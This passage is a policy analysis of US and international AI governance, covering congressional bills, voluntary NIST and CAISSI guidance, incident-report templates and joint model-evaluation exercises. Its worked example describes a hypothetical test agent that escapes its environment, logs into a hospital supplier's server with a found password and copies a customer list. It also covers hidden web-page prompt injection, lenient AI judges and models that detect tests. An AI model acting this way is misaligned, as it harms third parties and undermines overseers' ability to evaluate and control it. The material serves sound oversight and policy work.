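Three more proposals were before Congress or in circulation by 4 December. Transformer, an AI policy publication, describes them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones.

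| Proposal | What would become binding | Who would enforce it | State law | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Transparency to government, accountability and risk assessment, through incident reports and licensed audits | The testing centre, now CAISSI | Overrides it | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Risk assessment and accountability, through evaluations and the power to block a model; no binding safety standards | New Commerce regulator | Keeps stronger state laws | Proposed and revised; not law |
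| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat) | Risk assessment and accountability, with approval needed before release | New Commerce regulator | Keeps stronger state laws | Proposed; not law |
| SAFE AI Act | All three, through government evaluators inside companies and liability for harm | New Commerce regulator, and courts | Keeps stronger state laws | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

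The MONITOR Act would be stricter than EU law on the most important point, because a developer would need permission to release its model rather than only having to file a report. Trump's argument about China applies most directly to this proposal, and much would depend on how quickly the regulator had to decide.

Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let the regulator stop a model without first setting binding safety standards. This could help the regulator keep up with the technology, but developers would have trouble predicting which models the regulator would stop, and a court might find the power too loosely defined. The EU has a milder form of the same problem because it does not define "acceptable" risk.

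Under the SAFE AI Act, developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That would probably settle the main question in the Hugging Face lawsuit for future cases. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow, a power with no close equivalent in the EU Act. Most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months, so even if Congress passed the proposal in early 2027, they would not apply until the second half of 2028.

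All four proposals focus on developers of advanced models. A Texas company that sells CV-screening software would probably have no new duties under any of them, and its rejected applicants would gain no right to an explanation. Congress is considering the part of the EU system that affects a few large developers, much as the states did.

### What the midterms change

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. Uuk, summarising a Financial Times report, writes that concerns about AI and data centres were part of the reason, according to voter surveys. Not all of those concerns imply support for EU-style rules, since someone who voted against a data centre because of electricity prices may have no opinion on whether OpenAI needs a licensed auditor.

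The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Bills that the old one has not passed will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then run the committees and decide which bills get a hearing and a vote. The outgoing Speaker, Mike Johnson, told reporters that consensus on AI was "elusive" and that technology had overtaken the solutions in an earlier House report.

Committee chairs could also subpoena the unpublished testing framework or, in 2027, the auditors' reports on the six companies. The White House might claim executive privilege over the framework, but a company would find it harder to resist a subpoena. Congress could therefore create some transparency without passing a law.

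The elections also make it much less likely that Congress will override state laws without replacing them. The 2025 moratorium failed even in a Republican-controlled Senate. But Executive Order 14365 remains in force, and the Justice Department doesn't need congressional approval to sue a state.

Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate. Neither party has held that many seats since 2010, so the Democrats will almost certainly need Republican support to pass a new law. Trump, who is in office until January 2029, can then veto the bill, and he still opposes federal legislation, according to Duball. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes.

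Congress could get around part of this obstacle with a spending bill, because a president who vetoes one risks shutting down the government. The bill could give CAISI more money or require an outside audit for federal AI contracts. A whole licensing system would be much harder to include.

A compromise is possible but not especially likely. Even the accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. Republicans and many AI companies want one national rule in place of state laws, and Democrats want binding duties. The Great American AI Act was an attempt to trade one for the other. But Trahan, who helped write it, now has a bill that would leave stronger state laws in place, and Democrats have less reason to give up those laws now that they have won both chambers.

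## What could NIST and CAISSI adopt without a new law?

Without a new law, NIST and CAISSI could publish voluntary versions of most of the documents the EU AI Act requires, including templates for technical documentation, a form for assessing a system's effect on people, and a standard report for serious incidents. They couldn't require companies to use these, but government buyers, courts and state legislatures sometimes can.

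### The instruments

NIST usually issues guidance in numbered documents called special publications. Staff publish a draft, take public comments, and issue a final version. The newest AI draft came out on 24 November 2026 and is open for comment for 90 days. The European standards bodies took more than three years to publish their first harmonised standard for the Act. The comparison is slightly unfair to them, because standards bodies from more than thirty countries have a say in a harmonised standard.

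A profile applies an existing framework to one sector, technology or task. NIST (2025) issued its guide to cybersecurity incidents as a profile of its Cybersecurity Framework, so companies that use the framework can fit incident response into it. NIST also plans a profile of the AI RMF for critical infrastructure. The EU Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. NIST could use this profile to recommend that grid operators keep event logs for at least six months, the minimum under the Act.

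Publishing a full crosswalk would take even less work. NIST could replace its two-page draft of January 2023 with an article-by-article comparison of the AI RMF and the Act as adopted. The Texas vendor could then see which of its AI RMF records would help with a European customer and which duties it hadn't started on. Officials may be reluctant to write the comparison because they are supposed to guard American companies against burdensome foreign rules.

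CAISSI can test models through agreements with their developers. It signed its first in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI, for access to major new models before and after release. Because the terms are negotiable, CAISSI could ask for the same access and freedom to publish that the EU's Code of Practice gives independent evaluators, though a developer could refuse to sign.

NIST also accredits private testing laboratories through a voluntary programme that dates from the 1970s. It could probably extend that programme to AI auditors. The six companies in the White House accord must hire auditors by the end of 2026, and no official body currently checks whether those auditors are competent.

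NIST staff also help draft international standards. The process is slow, but it could give American text legal weight in Europe if an international standard became a harmonised EU standard.

### How a voluntary document gains force

The best precedent comes from cybersecurity. NIST's SP 800-171 lists requirements for protecting sensitive government information on contractors' computers. It doesn't bind contractors by itself, but the Defense Department wrote it into contracts and gave companies until the end of 2017 to comply. The Justice Department can sue a contractor that falsely claims to meet such terms. In 2025, Raytheon and Nightwing, which had bought part of Raytheon's business, paid $8.4 million to settle such allegations.

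Agencies could also write AI guidance into federal contracts. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies that buy large language models to ask vendors for documents such as an acceptable use policy and a model card, which summarises how a model works and how well it performs. The aim was to keep political bias out of the answers, but an agency could use a similar clause to demand a risk assessment or prompt reporting of incidents. Such clauses only affect companies that want federal contracts, as the large developers generally do. A firm that sells CV-screening software to private retailers may never bid for a federal contract, but those retailers can still write the AI RMF into their contracts with it.

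Courts can use voluntary documents as well. Fryc, in *Incentives or Obligations?*, argues that the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 are becoming legal requirements in practice, because judges look at industry standards when they decide whether a company took reasonable care. Judges' use of industry standards is well established, but the evidence does not yet support the claim about AI. The decisions Fryc cites on reasonable care are from 2000 and 2012 and involve a school district and a cruise line. Fryc cites no case in which a judge measured an AI company against NIST's framework.

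Following a standard doesn't always protect a company. Fryc lists manufacturers that met industry standards but still had trouble showing good faith because they had resisted safer designs to save money or had failed to warn of a danger they knew about. A vendor that measured a gap between men and women, recorded it as the AI RMF recommends and then sold the software without disclosing it could have the same trouble.

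Under the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act, a company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review while substantially complying with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. The statute refers to the Profile's most recent version, so NIST can change what a company relying on it must do to qualify by revising the Profile, without a new law.

The defence matters only where a vendor would otherwise be liable. The Texas ban covers only intentional discrimination, so a vendor whose software unintentionally shortlists too few women doesn't need the defence.

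Fryc compares the different designs other states have tried. California and New York require large frontier developers to disclose how they use national and international standards. If a developer writes a NIST method into its published framework, California's attorney general can then hold the developer to it. Montana requires companies that use AI in critical infrastructure to have a risk management framework that takes such standards into account, which would give NIST's planned profile limited legal force there.

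Some of the bills are closer to the EU's approach. One in Washington State would presume that a company following the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001 complies with the statute, much like the European presumption of conformity. Bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont would shield developers from product liability suits in return for testing their systems and filing a data sheet with the attorney general. The sheet would cover intended uses, datasets, foreseeable risks and adversarial test results, which make up a good part of the EU's technical documentation.

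### How close the recent NIST drafts come to EU rules

NIST's November draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (SP 2400-801, 2026), is about uplift, meaning how much an AI model helps people do something compared with what they could do without it. For safety, the tasks that matter are dangerous ones, such as making a weapon. The draft is open for comment until 22 February 2027. The EU's Code also mentions experiments that measure uplift, but the developer decides how to design them.

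The design can decide the answer. Suppose a developer gives 60 biology students a harmless stand-in for one step in making a pathogen. Half of them may use the model, and the others have only the internet. With the model, 12 of 30 succeed, and without it, 6 of 30 do:

uplift = 12/30 − 6/30 = 40% − 20% = 20 percentage points

With groups this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to +43 points. The developer could truthfully report no statistically significant uplift from a model that had doubled the success rate. With 300 students in each group and the same rates, the interval would be about 13 to 27 points, and the uplift would be statistically significant. A shared method that covered how many people to test, and with what skills, would also help the AI Office, which receives the results of such studies but has no harmonised standard for judging them.

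NIST has also drafted advice on more ordinary tests. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a draft meant to make evaluations of language models more valid, transparent and reproducible. A shared practice could settle how developers count refusals, the problem that Martino Lena found in the GPT-6 Astra tests. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presents an August draft that starts from the fact that requirements and methods vary by field. This draft looks more useful for the Act's high-risk systems, since a hiring tool and a surgical robot need different tests.

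Two other drafts deal with attacks and misuse. NIST (2026) is taking comments until 18 December on a taxonomy of attacks on AI agents, which it hopes later standards will use as a common vocabulary. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Guidelines* (2024), a web page last updated in January 2025, is a second draft of advice to developers on preventing deliberate misuse of their models. The guidance is probably the closest the centre has come to the risk management part of the EU's Code.

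In July 2026 NIST also announced a testing platform, the AI Technology Evaluation. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the platform will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. If developers can't see the data beforehand, they can't train a model to pass.

NIST has used voluntary tests to good effect before. In 2019 it reported on 189 face recognition algorithms that no law had required developers to submit. Many wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. NIST published the results for each algorithm, so customers could compare suppliers.

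NIST's work on incidents is less advanced. IR 8621, its November report, summarizes what participants said at the May workshop about attacks on AI systems and about harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. NIST's slide deck *AI Incident Management* divides the planned guidance into two workstreams. One updates cybersecurity practice for attacks on AI, and the other covers misuse and malfunction, with a focus on national security and public safety. If a hiring tool unlawfully rejected thousands of women, the incident could be reportable in the EU as a breach of fundamental rights law but fall outside both NIST workstreams.

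The October guidance on incidents in training and testing comes closer to the EU's Code. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls it the government's most detailed cybersecurity advice on securing AI test environments. The agencies want independent auditors to assess companies' controls, and executives to take part in decisions to pause or restart a project. They also warn against relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. But Chris Painter, president of the testing organisation METR, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on AI for this monitoring, because there is too much data for people to read. The agencies can't compel companies to follow their advice.

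### Worked example: an incident report

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) includes a practice headed "Notify Government". A template would show companies what to write in these notifications. The simplest way to make one is to copy the contents prescribed by the EU's Code and change the recipient.

Suppose a Californian developer has a model on the European market and, on 1 March 2027, tests a new agent built on that model. The agent finds a badly configured gateway, logs in to a hospital supplier's server with a password it found online, and copies a customer list. Staff notice on 3 March and shut the agent down. Nobody is hurt, and the company finishes the clean-up on 20 April.

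| Field | EU rules | Entry in a voluntary NIST template | What is lost without a duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of event | Listed harm or serious cybersecurity breach | Control incident: the agent left its test environment uninstructed | The company alone decides whether the event counts |
| Dates | Start and end, or best estimates | 1 to 3 March; staff noticed on 3 March | No official can check when staff really noticed |
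| Model | The model involved | Name, version and safeguards in place during the test | The company can withhold the name of an unreleased model |
| Harm | The damage and who suffered it | Copied customer list; the company told the supplier on 4 March | The supplier may never find out |
| Chain of events | What led to the harm | Gateway, password, log-in, copying | The company can leave out its own mistakes |
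| Evidence | Material showing the model's involvement | List of the agent's logs, which the company keeps for investigators | CAISSI can't demand the logs |
| Response | Steps taken and planned | Stopped the agent, closed the gateway | No authority can order further steps |
| Advice to authorities | What officials should do | Warn other users of the same gateway | Little, since the company has no reason to hide this |
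| Root cause | Inputs, outputs and failed safeguards | The test team had skipped a security check | Possibly the whole field, on a lawyer's advice |
| Related patterns | Findings from monitoring, including near-misses | Two earlier attempts by the same agent | The company may not look for any |
| Timetable | First report within 5 days, updates every four weeks, final report within 60 days of resolution | 8 March, 5 April, 19 June | The dates become targets |

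The template could cover more than the EU duty by letting companies report near-misses on their own, before a serious incident occurs. The American agencies define a near-miss as an event that didn't become a control incident but presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Under the Code, near-misses matter mainly as background to a serious incident.

The American definition is also too narrow. NIST, NSA and CISA count only uninstructed actions, so if the agent had obeyed a command that a hacker had hidden on a web page, the break-in would not be a control incident, even though the damage to the supplier would be the same. A good template would cover both cases and let the company tick a box for the cause.

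Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, NIST would generally need approval from the White House budget office to put the same questions to ten or more companies, even if answering were voluntary. NIST could avoid this requirement by publishing the questions as an optional reporting template, but then no single office would receive all the reports.

The hardest problem to fix with voluntary incident reporting is that the number of reports doesn't reliably show how many incidents a developer has had. Suppose a careful developer has 10 incidents and reports them all, while a careless one has 30 and reports 3. Anyone counting reports would conclude that the careful developer was more than three times as dangerous, when it had a third as many incidents. Officials can also infer almost nothing when a company reports no incidents, whereas under a legal duty they would know that it had either had none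 or broken the law.

Voluntary reporting can still work if people gain something by it. American pilots send roughly 100,000 reports a year to a confidential system that NASA has run since 1976. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can normally avoid a penalty from the Federal Aviation Administration. NIST can't offer the same incentive because it has no penalties to waive. The cybersecurity agency, CISA, can offer a little more. Under a 2002 law, critical infrastructure information that a company volunteers to CISA can be exempt from public records requests, and opponents can't use the submission against the company in a civil case.

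A developer with European customers may already have to write much of this report for the AI Office. Sending a copy to CAISSI would take little extra work, which is a good reason for NIST to keep the European fields instead of creating its own.

### Can CAISSI do the work?

A few people could write the templates. Testing models takes more staff, as well as computing power and the developers' cooperation. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) gives CAISSI's budget as $10 million a year, about one-eighth that of the UK's AI Security Institute, which would therefore have roughly $80 million. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year including overheads, $10 million pays for 40 people and no computing time. The AI Office's model evaluation unit has 36 people, so the EU isn't far ahead in staff, but it can legally require access to a model.

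CAISSI's leadership has been unstable too. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. A company negotiating a testing agreement can't know who will run the centre when its model is ready.

The halt in publishing evaluations is probably worse than either problem. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped releasing reports on how safely particular systems performed. NIST still publishes guidance, including the November draft on uplift, but customers can't use guidance alone to compare models the way they could use NIST's results to compare face recognition software.

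CAISSI's independence is also in doubt. Two former officials told the Associated Press, on condition of anonymity, that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or tone down findings on cybersecurity or biological weapons to suit the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to do such work. Others think a centre closer to the president would be more prominent and perhaps better funded. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

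Both readings could be right, since a president can give an agency more money and less freedom at the same time. The arrangement may not explain the halt in publication, which Congress was already asking about in August. A better test will come when the centre next finds problems with an American model, since the model it evaluated in April, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was Chinese.

### Which duties could start now?

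The table sorts the main EU duties by what an American version of each would need. "Guidance" means NIST could publish the American version with its current powers and roughly its current staff.

| EU duty | What it needs | American route |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation and instructions for deployers | Guidance | Templates linked to the AI RMF |
| Event logs for at least six months | Guidance | A recommendation in a profile |
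| Continuous risk assessment | Guidance | Already in the AI RMF |
| Impact assessment by deployers | Guidance | A form limited to harms that American law recognises |
| Summary of training content | Guidance | A voluntary template |
| Contents of an incident report | Guidance | The template above |
| Evaluation of the most capable models | Money and access | Testing agreements with published results |
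| Independent outside assessment | Money and access | Accredited auditors, with developers' consent |
| Analysis of incidents across companies | Money and access | One office that receives and compares reports |
| Compulsory incident reports | Statute | Congress or a state |
| Power to demand documents, order corrections or recall a model | Statute | Congress; narrower powers for states |
| Bans, and conformity assessment before sale | Statute | Congress or a state |
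| A rejected applicant's right to an explanation | Statute | Congress or a state |

Voluntary guidance avoids the First Amendment problem that threatens American disclosure laws, because it does not force companies to speak. NIST could therefore ask developers to estimate the risk of a catastrophe, an estimate that a legislature would have trouble requiring.

Federal agencies are a partial exception to the last four rows, because the president can set rules for their use of AI that only a legislature can impose on private employers. Agencies already publish yearly inventories of their AI systems and must assess the impact of "high-impact" ones. If a federal agency bought the Texas vendor's software to rank job applicants, the president could order the agency to register the software, complete a European-style impact assessment and explain the ranking to rejected applicants. A private retailer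 in Denver using the same software would have to do this only if state law required it.

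## Can there be common international benchmarks for AI safety?

Engineers use "benchmark" to mean a test with a fixed set of tasks and a scoring method, which lets people compare models. Diplomats often use it to mean a level of conduct that companies in every country should meet, such as testing a model before release or reporting a break-in within five days. Governments have made real progress towards shared tests since 2024, but they have agreed on much less about conduct. The United States joined neither of the two main statements on conduct in autumn 2026.

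Rules on developers' conduct depend partly on how models are tested. If a treaty banned the release of models that can break into hospital networks, and American and European testers got different results for the same model, the developer could reasonably ask which result counted.

### The network of government testers

The members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute. The network started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name about a year later, dropping the word "safety" as the US testing centre had done. It has no power over companies, but it brings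 together that centre and the EU's AI Office, the two offices that would most need to trust each other's results.

The network has published three joint tests:

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | School maths, reading comprehension, knowledge in 14 languages | Harmful requests in ten languages | Agents faced with fraud, private data and hacking tasks |
| Led by | US, UK and Singapore | Singapore (language tests) | Singapore (fraud and data leaks), UK (hacking) |
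| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Four tested as agents, two used as judges, all anonymised |
| Size | Three public benchmarks | Over 6,000 newly translated prompts | About 1,500 tasks on fraud and leaks; 119 on hacking |
| Main finding | Scores for one model differed by up to 9 points | Safeguards slightly weaker outside English | Automated judges often disagreed with people |

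The institutes mainly wanted to compare their methods, so the results are not safety ratings. Anyone can download the weights of most of the models they tested, so the testers rarely needed a developer's permission.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no published joint test after July 2025. The US did not take part in the last joint test, although the hacking tests used code from the US testing centre. The network therefore has no public record of how well its members' results agree on the much stronger agents of 2026.

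Adan and colleagues also found that the institutes that led each of the three exercises ran the models, while Kenya and Canada have no documented runs of their own. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran and scored them with its own tools. The automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so Kenya knew one of the problem languages well but had little control over the scoring. A country in that position can contribute to a shared test but can't easily check the result. This is less of a problem for the EU and the US, which can both run models themselves.

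### Why testers get different results

In the first exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers gave the same model the same school maths problems, with eight worked examples and an instruction to reason step by step. According to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the Americans measured 96.4% accuracy, the British 94.8% and the Singaporeans 89.9%. The teams compared code and logs and traced the gap to differences in how their software read the answers and how long it let the model reason. Singapore's score for the same model then rose to 96.2%.

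The reading test produced a larger gap, which was not caused by a bug. The model scored 82.7 out of 100 in the American test, 77.5 in the Singaporean and 73.3 in the British. The American testers asked it to reason step by step and spent longer refining the prompt, while the other two teams gave basic instructions. The American score is closer to what the model can do with expert help, and the British score is closer to what an ordinary user might get. In tests of hacking or weapons capabilities, the higher score is usually more relevant because a determined attacker will also refine the prompt.

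In the third exercise, testers from the UK, Australia and the EU AI Office changed one setting at a time while two models tried to solve hacking puzzles. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the choice of benchmark mattered most, and that neither a different prompt nor the loss of a single tool had a significant effect. This is limited evidence, because the testers tried only a few variations on two models.

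Seah and colleagues found that one model got worse as they raised the "temperature", the setting that makes a model's output more random. They call it Model E, but UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary of the same work, calls it Model F. The labels were presumably swapped in one of the two, which is a reason to publish the logs.

The test environment can also distort results. The models ran into faults in the virtual machines on 13% to 40% of the hacking tasks they failed. A stronger model would probably have worked around them, but an institute with better-maintained machines might have reported a higher success rate for the same models.

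Scoring is also difficult when there is no single right answer. For example, testers had to decide whether an agent that sends someone's personal data to a doctor without anonymising it has done anything wrong. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) found that models answering in French, Korean, Japanese or Farsi avoided refusing outright because a blunt refusal would seem impolite. A scorer who looked only for a plain "no" could miss these indirect refusals.

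Institutes increasingly use a second model as a judge, because people can't read thousands of transcripts. In the third exercise, one judge model disagreed with human reviewers about 23% of the time and the other about 28%. Suppose people pass 40 of 100 runs as safe and the judge disagrees with them on 28. The judge would pass 68 runs if all its errors were lenient and 12 if they were all strict. In the exercise, the judges tended to be too lenient in most languages, so an institute that relied on them could well have reported that an agent was safer than it was.

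A model may also behave differently when it detects signs of a test. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends that testers report any sign of this, but warns that a model can detect a test without mentioning it. If one institute builds a convincing imitation of a company's network and another uses an obvious mock-up, the model might behave well only in the mock-up. Even if both institutes recorded its behaviour correctly, neither could be sure how it behaves in real use.

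### How much can chance explain?

Two institutes can also disagree when they do everything the same way. Suppose an agent succeeds in 60 of 100 attempts at breaking into a practice network. The standard error, which measures how much the success rate would vary by chance from one set of 100 attempts to the next, is

√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points.

Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95% interval:

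60% ± 9.6 points, or roughly 50% to 70%.

Suppose CAISI reports these 60 successes and the AI Office, using an identical set-up, gets 50 out of 100. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +24 percentage points. Because it includes zero, the two results are consistent with the same true success rate, and neither institute has necessarily made a mistake.

Random variation in test results matters if a law or treaty contains a threshold. Suppose developers had to add safeguards to any model that succeeded in more than 65 of 100 attempts. A model with a true success rate of 60% would still exceed that limit in roughly one test in eight. A developer could repeat the test until it got a favourable result, and a strict regulator could do the same until it got an unfavourable one. Governments would therefore have to agree on the limit, the number of attempts and how to treat uncertainty.

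More attempts narrow the interval, but slowly. With 1,000 attempts, it shrinks to about 3 points either way. The testers in the third exercise allowed up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, so 1,000 attempts at one task could use 2.5 billion tokens.

Repeating the same tasks is also less informative than adding new ones. The testers gave each model ten attempts at each of the 40 puzzles in Cybench, a hacking benchmark. If those were 400 independent trials with a 60% success rate, the interval would be about 5 points either way. But a model may get the same result on all ten attempts at a puzzle. If that happened with every puzzle, there would be only 40 independent results, and the interval for the model's general hacking ability would be about 15 points either way. Two institutes that use the same 40 puzzles would still get almost the same score, so their agreement could make the result look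 more certain than it is.

Running a test more times makes the result more precise, but it does not correct errors caused by a faulty scorer or by a model that has detected that it is being tested.

### What the testers have agreed on

The network published its first best-practice guide in July 2026. It recommends that evaluators choose their settings on one set of questions and report results from another, run each question several times, give confidence intervals and check automated judges against human ones. It also recommends recording the exact model version, the company hosting it and whether safeguards were on. These practices would have prevented or explained many of the disagreements in the joint tests.

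The guide builds on a NIST draft, so the international text already includes American methods. It also notes that the EU's Code of Practice requires evaluations to be reproducible and to have internal and external validity. An American laboratory that followed the guide would already be doing much of what the Code requires.

However, the guide covers only automated tests of models, mostly of their capabilities. It leaves out agents, attempts to get around safeguards, studies of how much a model helps people do something dangerous, and the interpretation of results. The omitted tests matter most for the four risks in the EU's Code. The network plans to work on agents next.

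Members agree that evaluators should report their methods in enough detail for others to repeat the test, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They have not agreed on how flexible a common report template should be or how much to publish about dangerous capabilities. A full description of a test for bioweapons skills could help someone acquire them.

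### Common standards for companies

Someone still has to decide what a company should do about its score on a shared test, and international standards are an obvious place to record that decision. Auditors can already check companies in Texas and Lyon against the same standard, ISO/IEC 42001. Newer standards from the same committee cover assessing an AI system's impact on people and the competence of auditors.

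Trade law gives governments a reason to use such standards. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, members should base their technical regulations on relevant international standards unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate. The EU nevertheless asked its own standards bodies to write new ones for the AI Act. One reason is that ISO defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", usually the organisation's own, while the Act addresses harm to health, safety and fundamental rights. If the CV-screening vendor's software treats women unfairly, a company using ISO's definition might worry first about lawsuits and lost customers. It could still adopt the same safeguards, or it could decide that the risk was worth taking.

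ISO/IEC 42001 leaves the vendor to decide how much bias is too much, which helps explain why countries with very different laws could all accept it. A standard that set a maximum gap between outcomes for men and women would be more useful to applicants, but far fewer governments would agree to it.

Writing more standards might not help. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025), a report funded by Google's charitable arm, cites a collection of more than 1,400 standards on or related to AI and argues that companies no longer know which ones to follow. Its lessons from other technologies, such as nanomaterials and telecommunications, include agreeing on definitions and measurements early and building trust by verifying claims. By those standards, the testing network is working on the right problem, though it started after the EU had passed its law.

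### The G7 reporting framework

The G7 countries took a lighter approach, adopting a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023 through the Hiroshima Process. The code lists eleven actions, including testing before release, reporting incidents and protecting model weights. In February 2025 the OECD launched a framework for reporting on the code. Companies answer a common questionnaire on how they identify risks, secure their models and govern themselves, and the OECD publishes the answers. About 20 organisations reported in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

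This is probably the easiest route for the US to accept, because the framework is non-binding and the US already belongs to both the G7 and the OECD. It also saves developers from answering the same questions separately for the US, the EU and Japan.

Companies answer the questionnaire largely in prose, and nobody checks whether the answers are true. A developer can call its adversarial testing "extensive" whether it took two days or two months. The questionnaire would be more useful if it asked for a few facts in a fixed format, such as how many days outside testers had access to the model, whether they could test it without safeguards, and how many serious incidents occurred in the past year. The Code of Practice already requires companies to give the AI Office much of this information.

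### What mutual recognition would need

Mutual recognition goes further, because one country's authorities accept an assessment carried out in another. In most trade agreements, they accept the work of the other country's inspectors but still apply their own rules. For example, an American laboratory tests a product against European law, and European authorities trust the result.

The EU and the US have agreed to accept each other's product assessments before. Their 1998 agreement lets American bodies chosen by NIST certify radio equipment for the European market, but its sections on electrical safety and medical devices never worked as planned. Regulators did not recognise each other's inspections of medicine factories across the whole EU until 2019, even though both sides already had strict laws and experienced inspectors.

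The AI Act leaves room for a similar arrangement. Article 39 allows an assessment body in another country to do the work of a European notified body if the EU has an agreement with that country. An agreement with the US would need at least the following:

- American assessors whom a public authority has approved and can remove, probably through NIST;
- finished European standards, so that assessors in both places check the same things;
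- a way for European authorities to see the full file and question the assessor;
- protection for trade secrets, and a procedure for suspending an assessor whose work turns out to be poor.

These conditions are demanding but not unusual in trade agreements. In August 2025 the EU and the US said they intended to recognise each other's car standards, which shows that the Trump administration does not oppose mutual recognition in principle.

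An agreement would mainly help makers of products that need an outside assessor, such as some biometric systems and medical devices. The Texas vendor would gain nothing, because it assesses its own CV-screening software. General-purpose models have no conformity assessment, so the AI Office would have to decide how much weight to give a CAISI test. A developer could already include the results in the report it sends to Brussels.

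Recognition would also be one-sided at first. American laboratories could certify products against European law, but European laboratories would have no comparable US federal AI law to certify against. The EU would gain little unless a trade deal gave it something else in return.

Even without a treaty, California, New York and Illinois could each amend their frontier laws to accept a copy of the incident report a developer has already sent to the AI Office, provided it arrives by the state's deadline.

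### The initiatives of 2026

The break-ins by AI agents over the summer made governments more ambitious. In September, leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission issued a statement, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the statement calls for mandatory testing before release, enough access for outside experts to judge the risks, common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. It also calls on UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene governments when AI reaches agreed levels of capability.

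Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore were among the signatories. The US, China, the UK, France, Japan and India were not, so most of the countries with the strongest AI industries were missing.

Canada has also proposed a Technology Stability Board. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Mark Carney chaired for seven years before he became Canada's prime minister. There, finance ministries, central banks and regulators, including American ones, agree on standards for the financial system and review one another's progress, but the board can't legally compel a country to do anything. An AI board like this might therefore suit the US government better than a UN agency with powers of its own.

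In November, France gathered a different group in Paris. The full text of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, although some press reports counted six governments and ten companies. The signatories include France, Japan, the UK, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not the US, China, Google or Meta.

The Paris text does more to standardize tests than conduct. Signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them, which could include testing protocols and tools. That would make it much easier to find out why two institutes disagree. On conduct, they promise to comply with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", which lets each country keep its own standards. Developers are to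 support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the text sets no deadlines.

Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. That deadline seems optimistic for a binding framework. The EU took more than three years to turn the Commission's proposal into a final AI Act, even though its members already shared a parliament and a court.

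Two countries can move faster than the UN. In October the UK and Canada renewed their partnership on AI security, and the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) lists coordinated evaluations, staff exchanges and joint work on technical standards among its aims. A few such agreements between institutes that already know each other could produce shared tests well before the UN produces a framework.

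### The American objections

The Trump administration objects to international bodies governing American technology. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the US rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". That objection is a serious argument against a world regulator that could block an American model, but a much weaker one against a common way of counting successes in a hacking test, because every government could still decide what to do with the result.

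A second objection concerns who sees American models first. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK's AI Security Institute until the US had reviewed them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes the reason as "because they're American companies". Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, notes that Anthropic had already declined once that month to submit a model for British testing.

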